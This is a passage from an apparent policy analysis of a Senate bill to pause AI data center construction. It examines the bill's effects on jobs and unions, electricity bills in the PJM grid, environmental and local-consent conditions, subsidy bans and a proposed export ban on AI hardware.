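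If the early harm is mainly in hiring, a law against AI layoffs would miss most of it. It could even make things worse for young people, because employers who can't cut staff later are often slower to hire.

### Would Sanders's own proposals prevent it?

The 2025 staff report also proposed remedies, including a 32-hour workweek with no loss in pay, a "robot tax" on large corporations, and rules giving workers at least 20% of the stock and 45% of the board seats at those corporations. The moratorium bill mentions none of these, but they are the best guide to what Sanders would want Congress to pass.

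A shorter week could prevent some displacement by spreading the remaining work among more people. If AI takes over part of the work in a department of 100 employees who each work 40 hours, for example, the employer could divide the rest evenly and keep all 100 on shorter hours. Sanders introduced a bill in 2024 that would have lowered the threshold for overtime pay from 40 hours to 32 over four years.

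| Hours of work left each week | Full-time jobs at 40 hours | Full-time jobs at 32 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 (AI does none) | 100 | 125 |
| 3,200 (AI does a fifth) | 80 | 100 |
| 1,600 (AI does three-fifths) | 40 | 50 |

The shorter week would save every job if AI did a fifth of the work, but only a few if it did three-fifths. Employers would pay the same salary for fewer hours, which would raise the cost of an hour's labor by 25% and make replacing people more attractive. Changing the overtime threshold would do little for the many salaried professionals who are exempt from overtime rules, including a lot of the accountants and programmers whose work AI can do.

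A robot tax could either prevent displacement or raise money for the workers harmed by it, depending on the rate, which the staff didn't specify. If a clerk costs $50,000 a year and software that does the same work costs $10,000, a tax of more than $40,000 would save the clerk's job and raise no money. A tax of $15,000 would leave the clerk unemployed but raise $15,000 for workers harmed by AI, which is how the staff wanted to use the revenue. Congress would also have to decide what counts as a robot, since a chatbot that lets nine accountants do the work of ten doesn't replace any particular accountant.

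Directors elected by workers could push for retraining or slower layoffs, but with 45% of the seats they would lose any vote if the other directors voted together. The stock would go to workers at large corporations as compensation, so a freelance translator who lost clients to AI would probably get nothing.

The biggest proposal is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Sanders introduced in June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the shares in a public fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The tax would apply to firms with at least $200 million in annual AI revenue, which would pay in stock rather than cash, according to Aruba Today's *Bernie Sanders pushes 50-percent public stake in AI giants*.

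Sanders's office estimated the fund would be worth $7 trillion. A 5% dividend would be $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans. That would replace about 2% of the lost pay of someone who had lost a $50,000 job, and people who had lost no income would get the same amount.

The fund could also prevent some displacement, because a seven-member commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it considered harmful. But most of the threatened jobs are at companies that buy AI rather than make it. To protect those jobs, the commission would have to stop AI companies from selling some of their most useful products, which would shrink the dividend.

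Critics told The Center Square that the act would put American AI companies at a disadvantage and lead to offshoring. It had no official cosponsors at introduction, according to Fortune (2026), though President Trump had also proposed a government stake in AI companies without specifying its size. The stake Sanders proposed would almost certainly satisfy the moratorium bill's wealth clause. A much smaller stake might too, and if Trump's interest lasted, the clause could be among the easier conditions to meet.

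### The labor standards

The condition on data center sites is more concrete because it lists prevailing wages, registered apprenticeship programs and project labor agreements, all of which federal law already uses.

The Davis-Bacon Act of 1931 requires contractors on federal construction projects above $2,000 to pay at least the prevailing wage, which the Labor Department sets for each trade and area. Under a rule adopted in 2023, the department uses the rate that most workers in the trade earn or, if no rate is that common, a rate that at least 30% earn. This method favors union rates, because workers in the same trade earn the same amount under a union contract. If 35 of a county's 100 electricians earn $60 an hour under a union contract and the other 65 earn various rates, the prevailing wage is $60.

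A registered apprenticeship is a paid training program approved by the Labor Department or a state agency. It combines classroom instruction with at least 2,000 hours of work, and apprentices' pay rises as they learn. The bill doesn't specify how many apprentices a site would need. Congress could copy the rule in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which made clean-energy tax credits five times larger for projects that paid prevailing wages and had apprentices work a minimum share of labor hours. That minimum is 15% for projects begun in 2024 or later.

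A project labor agreement sets pay, hours and a way to settle disputes for a whole site before anyone starts work, and usually bans strikes. Nonunion contractors can normally bid, but they have to accept the agreement's terms and often have to hire through the union. In 2022 President Biden ordered federal agencies to require these agreements on most construction projects costing $35 million or more.

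Governments usually impose such standards as a condition of receiving public money. Twelve states besides New Jersey have wage or labor requirements for data center tax incentives, according to *Unions flex muscle as states weigh data center rules* (Plautz, 2026). But another of the bill's conditions for lifting the moratorium is a ban on government subsidies for new and upgraded AI data centers, so there would be no tax break to withhold from a developer that paid too little. Congress would have to regulate private construction directly, as it does through the minimum wage. It has the power to do that, but applying all three standards to a whole private industry would go well beyond current law.

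### What counts as a union job?

The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, is stricter than the bill. Under the summary, new construction and upgrades "must use union labor to create union jobs," while the bill requires only that the site create union jobs. A developer could therefore hire some nonunion crews under the bill, though a project labor agreement would put them on union terms. The summary's wording would also be hard to enforce in states with right-to-work laws, such as Texas, where no one can be required to join a union or pay it dues.

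The law makes permanent data center jobs harder to unionize than construction jobs. Construction companies may sign a union contract before they hire a crew, but employers in other industries generally can't recognize a union until a majority of the workers want one. Even if a data center operator promised not to campaign against a union, its technicians might still vote against one. Since the bill sets no minimum number of union jobs, temporary construction jobs might be enough to meet its requirement.

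Most of the jobs are in construction. OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate campus in Saline Township, Michigan, is a 1.4-gigawatt project built under a national labor agreement. When Governor Gretchen Whitmer announced it in October 2025, it was expected to create more than 2,500 union construction jobs and about 450 permanent jobs on site. Roughly 700 union tradespeople were working there by the following summer, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026).

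The forecast works out to one permanent job for every 3 MW. At that ratio, a site just above the bill's 20 MW threshold would employ about seven people, though small sites probably need more staff per megawatt. The standards that Pennsylvania Governor Josh Shapiro proposed in May do not address permanent jobs, but would require developers to create at least 200 construction jobs, Plautz reported.

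Jason Shedlock, who leads Maine's building trades council, objects to politicians who dismiss data center work as temporary. "The construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs," he told Plautz. He's right that an electrician can build a career out of two-year projects. But that career depends on always having another project, which is why a moratorium is so threatening to these unions.

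### The building trades' objection

Data centers account for about 2.3% of US construction spending, or $50 billion a year, according to Bloomberg Law's *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use* (2026). Plautz put the share at nearly 30%, but that can't be right for all construction, because total spending would then be less than $170 billion.

Some union locals depend on data centers far more than one would expect from the national figure. Data centers provide at least 40% of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio, and at least half of those worked by members of the electrical workers' local in metropolitan Washington, officials told Levy (2026), in *Unionized workers form alliance with rich tech giants on AI data centers*. Some of that work could continue under the moratorium because the bill wouldn't stop ordinary data centers or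 power plants, but demand for many of the power plants would weaken.

In May, the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers urged its roughly 900,000 members to lobby Congress against any ban on data center construction and for strong labor standards. The union's *‘Essential to the Future of AI’* (2026) offers them a toolkit for contacting their representatives. Bomey reported that by October the electrical workers and plumbers had partnered with OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone to fight moratoriums.

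Mark McManus, president of the plumbers' and pipefitters' union, argues that if his union opposed data centers, they "would still be getting built." That is a good reason for one union not to boycott the work, but it doesn't apply to a federal ban, which would stop nonunion builders too. His argument about market share is more relevant. He told Levy that an internal survey found his members on more than 90% of US data center projects, a share the union doesn't have in many other industries. In July, after Representative Frank Pallone of New Jersey endorsed a national moratorium, UA's *Rep. Pallone Pushes Data Center Moratorium; GP McManus Responds* (2026) called on members to fight such proposals at every level of government.

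The bill would require project labor agreements everywhere, which would bring these unions a lot of work that now goes to nonunion crews. Only about a third of data center construction labor is union, according to an Associated General Contractors of America estimate that Levy cites. But NABTU (2026), the federation of building trades unions, supports Senator Chris Van Hollen's Power for the People Act, which has worker protections for data center construction and doesn't require a halt. Its members would have little reason to prefer a bill that offered similar protections only after a stoppage with no end date.

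### Unions that want a slowdown

Other unions are more worried about the AI that the data centers will run. National Nurses United has endorsed the moratorium bill, and its co-president Jamie Brown accuses hospital executives of using untested AI to justify unsafe staffing and replace nurses' judgment. The AAUP, which represents university faculty, also supports the bill. Sara Nelson, who leads the flight attendants' union, wants to "slow down and have some regulation in place," but her union hadn't formally endorsed the bill as of June, Bloomberg Law reported.

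About half a dozen union leaders joined Sanders at an April press conference on the moratorium, but only Nelson and the nurses' representative explicitly backed a slowdown. Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers, the AAUP's parent union, said afterward that her union was calling for safeguards, not a moratorium.

The AFL-CIO, the federation most of these unions belong to, took a middle position in June. It resolved that union labor should build data centers, that technology companies should pay their share of energy and water costs, and that workplaces need more safeguards on AI. Nelson thought the resolution fell short. In November, labor organizer Stephen Lerner's *It's Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (Portside, 2026) urged unions to oppose data centers outright.

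The March announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office doesn't mention construction workers. Sanders argues more broadly that AI threatens blue-collar as well as white-collar jobs. In April, he said it would be reckless to "throw millions of people out on the street" without a plan, Shapero reports in *Bernie Sanders, labor leaders warn of AI risks for workers*. The AAUP goes further and rejects what it calls a false choice between good union jobs and democratic oversight of technology.

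Anyone laid off during the moratorium would face that choice. Todd Vachon, a labor researcher at Rutgers University, told Bloomberg Law that when there is no construction, union members live on unemployment benefits until those run out. An electrician out of work for three years gains little from better standards on sites built afterward. The bill provides no income support for these workers, though Congress could add some, like the support it provided for decades to people who lost their jobs to imports.

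## What does the bill require for electricity customers, communities and the environment?

Section 3(b)(1)(C) of the U.S. Senate text sets four conditions, besides the one on union jobs, for AI data centers built or upgraded after the moratorium ends. They cover utility bills, the environment, local consent and government subsidies. They would not apply to a site that was already open and is never upgraded again.

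None of the four sets a numerical limit, so Congress would have to decide how much of an increase or how much harm is too much.

### How a data center changes other people's bills

Part of every electricity bill pays for power plants, lines and substations, which cost about the same however much power people use. Utilities spread these fixed costs over all the electricity they sell. A new data center therefore lowers other customers' bills if it pays more than it costs to serve, and raises them if it pays less.

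Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $500 million a year and sells 5 million megawatt-hours (MWh) a year, so fixed costs come to $100 per MWh. A data center then adds 1 million MWh a year, or about 114 MW around the clock. If everyone pays the same rate, the effect on that rate depends on how much new equipment the utility has to build.

| New fixed costs each year | Fixed costs per MWh | Effect on a home using 10.5 MWh a year |
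|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $86.67 | Saves $140 |
| $100 million | $100.00 | None |
| $150 million | $108.33 | Pays $88 more |

In the last case, the utility could protect its other customers by charging the data center the full $150 million. But if the utility had borrowed the money over 30 years and the company left after five, someone else would have to make the remaining 25 years of payments, unless the contract required the company to keep paying.

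A data center can also raise bills by increasing the price of capacity, even if it pays for all its own equipment. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states and Washington, DC, uses auctions to pay power plants to be available when demand peaks. Every plant in an auction generally gets the same price, which has to be high enough to attract the most expensive plant that PJM needs.

Suppose existing customers need 1,000 MW at $100 per megawatt per day, which costs them $36.5 million a year. A data center then needs another 100 MW, and the next available plant costs more, so the price rises to $130 for everyone. Existing customers now pay about $47.5 million a year for the same 1,000 MW, about $11 million more than before, even though the data center pays the market price for its own share.

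### The evidence from PJM

The best-known estimates of this effect come from PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics (2026). It attributes to data centers $6.3 billion (38.2%) of the charges in the auction before July 2026 and $29.4 billion (46.2%) of the charges over the last four auctions. *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026) puts total charges for the four auctions at $63.6 billion.

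The $6.3 billion is roughly $95 for each of the about 66 million people PJM serves, although businesses, including the data centers themselves, pay a good part of it. Utility Dive (2026) reported that data centers accounted for $10.48 per MWh, or 9%, of PJM's wholesale power price from January to July 2026. A home using 10.5 MWh a year would pay an extra $110 if its utility passed all of that on. How much reaches households depends on the utilities and state commissions (Industrial Info Resources, *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*).

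The monitor's estimate leaves out any effect data centers have on the price of energy itself or on transmission costs. A price cap also held the latest auction to $325 per megawatt per day. Without the cap, the auction would have cleared at $554.72, according to Techstrong.it.

But data centers' effect on capacity charges explains at most about a third of the recent rise in PJM's wholesale power costs. The total cost rose from $76.16 to $114.50 per MWh between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge*. Capacity charges rose from $6.39 to $19.61, and higher energy prices account for much of the rest of the increase.

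Much of the capacity cost comes from data centers that don't exist yet, because PJM buys capacity for future years based on demand forecasts. The monitor estimated that these projects accounted for $6.2 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction, according to Utility Dive. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut* (Howland, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the monitor and state ratepayer advocates asked PJM to postpone its next auction until it had removed data centers from the forecast. This complicates the bill's condition, because a planned site can raise electricity bills years before it uses any power, and if the developer abandons the project, there is no data center to hold responsible.

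Others put more of the blame on PJM. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy. In *Full of Cold Air*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, they estimate that errors in the model will cost the region's residents $12 billion from 2025 to 2027. PJM itself has concluded that its capacity market can't secure enough supply in its current form, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), a report from New Jersey. But when the auction for 2027–28 fell 6,517 MW short of its reliability target, PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributed the gap to an "unprecedented surge in data center load" and supply chain problems.

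Both explanations could well be right, because growing demand can raise prices and a badly designed auction can raise them more than necessary. The cause hardly matters under the legislation, since the condition depends on whether electricity bills go up and makes no exception for a grid operator's mistakes.

### States where demand grew and prices fell

The main evidence on the other side is *Factors Influencing Recent Trends in Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (2025), by Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm. The paper compares states from 2019 to 2024 and finds that growth in electricity use tended to lower average retail prices. Inflation-adjusted prices generally fell in the states where demand grew fastest and rose where it shrank. This is the result expected from the first row of the table above, because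 the utilities had spare capacity and spread their fixed costs over more sales.

North Dakota was one of the states with fast growth and falling real prices. *Fedorchak Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan Ratepayer Protection Act*, from Fedorchak's office, says the state also makes large customers cover the costs they impose on the system, so good rules may explain its falling prices as much as data centers do.

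The study is good evidence that a data center doesn't have to raise anyone's bill, but weaker evidence about sites built after a moratorium. Companies like to build where power is cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to separate the effect of growth on prices from the effect of prices on growth. The average price across all customers can also fall because more of the power goes to large users, who pay lower rates than households. And the data end in 2024, before the costs of PJM's most expensive capacity auctions reached customers' bills. Wiser and colleagues cautioned that the pattern might not continue if new supply became scarce or costly.

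The two bodies of evidence are broadly consistent. Data centers seem to have helped other customers where the grid had spare capacity and hurt them in PJM, where capacity ran short.

### What would count as an increase?

Electricity bills rise for many reasons. Representative Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat, said in July that they had risen by more than 18% on average in a year and a half (Castor (2026), in *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks*). If regulators compared each year's bills with the last, almost any new data center would appear to have raised them. The sensible comparison is with what customers would have paid without the data center, but nobody can observe that. Someone would have to model it, and companies would dispute the model.

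A single data center would often be too small for any model to reliably detect its effect on prices. One just above the bill's 20 MW threshold would equal about one seven-thousandth of the 145,777 MW of capacity that PJM procured in its auction for 2027–28. Three hundred of that size would need about as much capacity as PJM was short. The condition refers to "the" data center, in the singular, so a developer could argue that its project is harmless on its own. If Congress accepted that argument, it would allow the increase it was trying to prevent.

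The condition also covers "utility or electricity bills," which presumably includes water and gas. A data center with its own gas turbines could raise home heating costs even if it drew no power from the electric grid.

Monitoring Analytics wants PJM to take data centers out of the regular auction and buy capacity for them in a separate one. In the earlier example, the data center alone would pay for the expensive plant, and existing customers would keep paying $100. This is probably the closest anyone has come to a practical way of meeting the condition in PJM, though data centers would still compete with everyone else for fuel and turbines.

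### The Ratepayer Protection Act

On September 16, 2026, the House passed a more modest bill on electricity costs, the Ratepayer Protection Act (H.R. 9340). The vote was 417 to 3, with only progressive Democrats opposed (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*). Castor led the bill with Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican.

The act contains a model rule for utilities. The version before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in July, the U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), would apply the rule to data centers with a peak demand of at least 100 MW that request or sign a power contract after the act becomes law. Each data center's rates would have to recover the "full, incremental cost" of any power plant or line that the utility needs to serve it. The data center would owe this even if it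 closed or cancelled its contract, and it would have to provide money or financial guarantees before the utility built anything.

States wouldn't have to adopt the rule, but their regulators would have to begin considering it within a year and decide within two. States that had already considered a similar rule would be exempt from this requirement.

This approach follows the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978, which the new act would amend. The Supreme Court upheld the approach in *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982). Ordering state regulators to adopt a federal rule would be subject to the same constitutional limit as ordering local officials to enforce the moratorium. Congress can avoid that limit by regulating the companies directly.

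Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on the Senate energy committee, proposed an alternative to the House bill that would require AI companies and other large customers to finance the grid infrastructure they need, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026). On September 17, he blocked quick passage of the House bill, and a Republican blocked his. A Senate vote to take up the House bill failed on September 30, with 57 in favor and 43 against; it needed 60 votes. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" (Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026)). Jon Husted, the Ohio Republican who led the effort in the Senate, replied that no other option remained that year.

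The Ratepayer Protection Act might not change much even if it became law. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners think it would "largely reinforce" a shift already underway, as more states adopt special rates for very large users (Howland, 2026, *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*). Data center lobbyists objected to late revisions in committee, which suggests the industry thought the act might have some effect (Davidson, 2026, *Data center lobby grumbles about reworked Ratepayer Protection Act*).

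Even if every state adopted the rule, the act wouldn't satisfy the moratorium bill's condition on utility bills. A 60 MW data center is too small for the rule to cover, and a company that upgraded its hardware under an old power contract might also be exempt. More importantly, the rule covers only the cost of equipment, so the data center in the capacity example could pay for every wire and transformer it needed and still cost its neighbors $11 million a year.

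Some equipment costs are hard to assign. A line from a substation to a data center plainly serves the data center, but the utility may also have to strengthen lines a hundred miles away that thousands of customers share. In July, ratepayer advocates from five states complained that federal energy regulators had left open who pays for those upgrades in the PJM grid region, according to *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* (Howland, 2026).

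### How much environmental harm is too much?

A new AI data center must not "exacerbate the threat of climate change or harm the environment." The bill doesn't specify how much pollution, water use or lost habitat would violate this requirement, or whether a company could offset harm in one place with improvements elsewhere.

The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, by Arman Shehabi and colleagues at Berkeley Lab, estimates that US data centers used 176 million MWh of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's consumption. Generating that electricity released about 61 million metric tons of carbon dioxide equivalent, around 1% of US greenhouse gas emissions. The data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons of water on site, less than Americans draw from public water systems in half a day. Generating their electricity consumed another 211 billion gallons at power plants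 and reservoirs.

These figures cover computing for email and bank records as well as AI, and they predate much of the recent construction. *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers in the USA* (2025), by Tianqi Xiao and colleagues, covers AI servers alone. It projects annual emissions of 24 to 44 million metric tons between 2024 and 2030, and an annual water footprint of roughly 190 to 300 billion gallons, including water used to generate power.

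A 100 MW data center that runs around the clock on its own gas turbines would use 876,000 MWh a year. At 0.4 metric tons of carbon dioxide per MWh, roughly the rate for an efficient gas plant, it would emit about 350,000 tons a year, about the same as 76,000 typical cars. Leaks from wells and pipelines would add methane, and the turbines would produce nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog.

The gas-powered site should fail the condition on almost any reading. The developer could argue that 350,000 tons is less than 0.01% of US emissions and can't noticeably change the climate, but every source is small next to the total, so exempting small contributions would exempt practically everything. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), although the question there was whether a state had suffered enough harm to sue.

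Suppose the company powers the same data center with new solar panels and batteries. Panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so the company would need at least 400 MW of them, covering perhaps four square miles. It would also need 1,400 MWh of storage to get through a 14-hour winter night. A week of cloud would still exhaust the batteries, so the company would probably keep gas turbines as a backup. If the turbines supplied 5% of the power, the site would emit about 18,000 tons a year, a twentieth as much as the gas-powered one.

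Read literally, the condition would block this site too. Its 18,000 tons of carbon dioxide would make climate change slightly worse, and its four square miles of solar panels would displace whatever lived there. Replacing the backup turbines with more batteries wouldn't satisfy the condition, because making chips, panels and concrete also causes emissions. The same standard would prevent anyone from building a hospital. A court would probably read in some minimum level of harm, but the bill provides no basis for deciding whether 18,000 tons exceeds it.

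It also matters that the solar farm is new, because if the company bought the output of an existing one, that farm's former customers would have to get their power elsewhere, often from gas. A company that buys enough renewable energy certificates to match its annual use can still rely on gas at night, since the certificates may be for solar power generated during the day. Congress would have to decide whether to require companies to match their use hour by hour.

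A company might instead build 800 MW of solar and send half to the grid, so that total emissions fell. Offsetting emissions this way seems reasonable for the climate, because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but it doesn't undo the local harm from soot or a drained wetland.

Water use depends heavily on location. At the 2023 national average, a 100 MW site would directly consume about 240,000 gallons a day, as much as 800 homes use. That might matter little near the Great Lakes but be a serious problem in an Arizona town where water levels in wells are falling. Evaporative cooling uses more water but less electricity, so a rule that minimized only water use could increase emissions.

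Most environmental laws handle these problems with thresholds and permits. The National Environmental Policy Act, for example, requires a detailed study only when a federal action would "significantly" affect the environment, and it doesn't forbid the harm. The Clean Cloud Act, which Senators Sheldon Whitehouse and John Fetterman introduced in 2025, is closer to what the condition requires, since it would charge data centers for emissions above a limit that falls over time. *Pallone plots data center crackdown* (Siegel, 2026) reports that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, plans to seek pollution rules and siting standards for data centers and complains that most states have no such rules. All of these approaches would have to allow some harm, as would any law that let construction restart.

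### Which communities would have to consent?

Under the local consent condition, "communities that would be affected" by a data center can "approve or reject" its construction or upgrading. The bill does not define these communities or specify how they would decide.

Support for local choice extends beyond the sponsors. Siegel reported that about half a dozen towns in Pallone's New Jersey district had recently imposed moratoriums or turned down major projects. Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, favors data centers but told the House during the debate on H.R. 9340 to "let locals make the choice."

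Deciding which locals count is difficult. Suppose a company wants to build a 300 MW data center in a town of 4,000 people, half a mile from a town of 20,000 that uses the same aquifer. The smaller town would collect property taxes, while the larger one would get much of the noise and the strain on its wells.

| Form of consent | Who decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Council vote | The host town's elected officials | Officials may negotiate in secret or ignore residents |
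| Referendum | The host town's voters | The larger town has no vote |
| Approval by both towns | Both councils or both electorates | The neighbor can block a project the host wants |

A council vote is arguably enough, since communities normally act through elected officials. But the bill says "affected" rather than "host," and the larger neighboring town is clearly affected. If each affected community can reject the project, that town has a veto.

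In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to annex the site of Project Blue, a large data center. Annexation would have given the project city water. The developer changed the cooling system and pursued the project on county land outside the city, where the county's supervisors had already approved a rezoning. Under the bill's condition, the county could claim that the community had approved the project while the city claimed that the community had rejected it, so a later law would need to specify which government's decision counts.

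The word "affected" could cover whole regions. A data center in Ohio can raise capacity prices in New Jersey because both states belong to the PJM power grid, so everyone in the region who pays a power bill is affected in some sense. Congress would almost certainly not hold a vote of 66 million people on a single data center. It could instead limit the term, perhaps to communities that would share the site's water supply, hear its fans or breathe its exhaust, and leave regional costs to the rule on electricity bills.

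Referendums are legally safe, since the Supreme Court allowed a city to put zoning changes to a popular vote in *City of Eastlake v. Forest City Enterprises* (1976). Letting nearby landowners decide would be riskier, because the Court struck down an ordinance of that kind in *Washington ex rel. Seattle Title Trust Co. v. Roberge* (1928).

A state that wanted data centers might also forbid its towns to refuse them, since a town has only the powers its state gives it. In *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), the Supreme Court declined to read a vaguely worded federal law as freeing towns from their own state's restrictions. Congress could avoid this problem by making it illegal to build an AI data center without written approval from the affected towns. A state that took away its towns' power to approve would then block data centers altogether.

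The condition also applies to upgrades, and it is again unclear what counts as one. If faster chips do, a data center might need a new vote every few years to replace its servers. Investors would hesitate to put billions of dollars into a data center if its neighbors could later block it from replacing its hardware. Residents might reasonably want that leverage, particularly if the company had broken earlier promises about noise or water. Congress could compromise by requiring a new vote only when an upgrade would increase the site's power or water use.

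Local vetoes may also steer data centers toward the places that most need the money. A town with a shrinking tax base might accept noise and pollution that a wealthy suburb would reject. That may be the right choice for the town, but the disparity is a reason not to substitute local consent for environmental rules.

### Would the subsidy ban override state tax law?

The most valuable state subsidy for data centers is usually an exemption from the sales tax that companies ordinarily pay on servers. If the developer of a 100 MW site bought $3 billion of chips and other equipment in a state with a 6% tax, the exemption would save it $180 million. The developer would save again each time it replaced the hardware. About three dozen states have offered such exemptions.

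Virginia's exemption cost $928 million in fiscal year 2023, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's audit commission. *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025), by Good Jobs First, a group critical of corporate subsidies, reported that Texas's estimated cost for fiscal 2025 rose from $130 million to $1 billion in less than two years. Costs can rise that quickly because most states don't cap the exemption, so it grows with every server a company buys.

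The argument for these exemptions is that they attract investment. Virginia's commission estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption wouldn't have come to the state without it. That is a good reason for Virginia to keep its exemption while other states have theirs, but a poor argument against a national ban, because much of that investment would have gone to another state instead. If no state could offer a subsidy, companies would choose sites for their power, land and fiber connections. A national rule is arguably the only way to end the competition between states, since a state that gives up its exemption alone is likely to lose projects.

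The bill wouldn't repeal any state's tax exemption by itself. It calls for a later law ensuring that "no government subsidy is provided", but that law probably couldn't order Virginia to tax servers or forbid it to exempt them. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal statute that barred states from authorizing sports betting, because Congress can't tell state legislatures what laws to pass.

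Congress could instead regulate the companies, by forbidding anyone to build or run a new AI data center that accepts a subsidy. State exemptions would remain in law, but those data centers could not use them. This works best where companies have to apply for the exemption, as in Virginia, because they can comply by not applying. Where an exemption is automatic, Congress might need a federal tax to recover what the company saved.

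The law would also need to define a subsidy. A tax break reserved for data centers would clearly count, but it is less clear whether the term covers a break that every manufacturer gets, a road the county widens for construction trucks, or the federal rule that lets any business deduct the cost of equipment early. Counting general tax rules would mean that every company is subsidized, but if the definition covered only breaks written for data centers, a state could get around it by renaming its exemption and extending it to a few other industries.

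A strict definition of "subsidy" could also work against the environmental condition. Federal law still gives a tax credit for large batteries, including those that would power a solar-powered data center at night. If that credit counts as a subsidy for the site's "construction, upgrading, or operation," the developer would have to give it up, and gas turbines would look cheaper by comparison.

Older data centers could also lose their tax breaks. The ban covers the operation of any AI data center that a company upgrades after the moratorium, so a Virginia site with years left on its exemption might lose the whole exemption by installing one new cooling loop. Its owner could well keep the old equipment, even if the new loop would save water and power.

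## What would the export ban do, and would data centers move abroad?

The conditions for lifting the moratorium would also decide which foreign countries could buy American hardware for AI. Section 4 of the U.S. Senate text orders the Secretary of Commerce to prohibit certain shipments from the day the bill becomes law. The ban would cover a shipment if:

1. it is an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer;
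2. it consists of "computing infrastructure hardware";
3. the hardware is for use in an AI data center, or otherwise for training or deploying AI models at scale; and
4. it goes to a country, or to a person in a country, without laws in effect that are "comparable" to those required to lift the moratorium.

The bill takes the terms in the first item from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the definitions in the U.S. Code (2020), sending servers from Texas to Frankfurt is an export, and sending them on from Frankfurt to Dubai is a reexport. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's use or user within one foreign country. A Frankfurt bank would make an in-country transfer if it sold its servers to an AI company in the same city, or if it kept them but switched them from bookkeeping to AI.

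The ban could therefore apply to hardware that left the United States years ago. AI data centers already open abroad could keep running, since running a computer doesn't transfer it to anyone. But an operator in Frankfurt couldn't import a replacement for a failed chip, while an American operator probably could swap in an identical one.

The hardware definition covers semiconductors, integrated circuits and "products containing integrated circuits," which includes phones, cars and most washing machines. Nearly all the limits on the ban's scope come from the end-use test in the third item. Under that test, an AI data center near Paris couldn't buy American network switches, storage drives or door badge readers, though a French accountant could still buy an American laptop.

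The sponsors' summary, *Section by Section*, describes a narrower ban than the bill does, on "US-origin advanced AI chips and computing hardware." The bill's ban is not limited to advanced hardware, and it can cover some chips made in foreign factories.

The bill's definition of an AI data center applies only to section 3, so a court would have to decide whether it also governs exports. A 30 MW liquid-cooled cryptocurrency mine in Norway could import American hardware under the term's ordinary meaning, but not under the bill's definition.

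A bigger drafting problem is that the end use doesn't have to take place in the country receiving the shipment. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has sent chips from its Arizona plant to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory. Read literally, the ban would stop that shipment even if the finished chip were going to an AI data center in Ohio, because hardware for AI use would be exported to Taiwan. A court might well limit the ban to hardware for use abroad, since the sponsors can't have meant to cut off American data centers from their own suppliers. Adding "in that country" after "end-use" would remove the ambiguity.

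### Would any country qualify?

Germany has a better case than most countries. Its employees elect works councils that have a say in layoffs and workplace technology, its power plants pay for their carbon emissions, and its towns draw up the land-use plans that determine where a data center can go. But the EU's AI Act relies mostly on developers to check their own compliance, even for high-risk uses such as hiring software, so it falls short of requiring government approval before release. Germany also has no law that shares the wealth of big technology companies with the public, and governments in the EU can subsidize data centers.

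The United Arab Emirates would fail on almost any reading. It doesn't permit independent trade unions, so a data center there couldn't create union jobs, and state-backed companies are building its largest AI sites.

China comes closer than the United States to meeting the first condition. Companies there have to register many generative AI services with the government and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public, though the government uses this review partly to control political speech, which is not Sanders's aim. China would fail other conditions because its only legal union federation answers to the Communist Party and its local governments subsidize data centers.

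The United States would not meet the bill's conditions either, because it has no general requirement for government approval of AI products and lacks most of the other laws on the list. This has no direct legal effect, since the ban doesn't apply to hardware that stays in the country. But foreign governments would have no American law to copy, only the bill's description of what such laws should achieve. The bill would also require foreign laws to be "in effect," while American laws would only have to be enacted.

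On a strict reading, no country would qualify on the first day, so the ban would be worldwide. But "comparable" is looser than "identical," and a sympathetic Secretary could decide that Germany's laws protect people about as well overall. The bill has no criteria for judging comparability and no procedure for countries to apply.

Congress has written this kind of test more carefully before. A 1989 law bars imports of shrimp caught with gear that may harm sea turtles unless the president certifies each year that the exporting country has a program comparable to the American one. That law specifies who decides and how often, and an American program existed for comparison.

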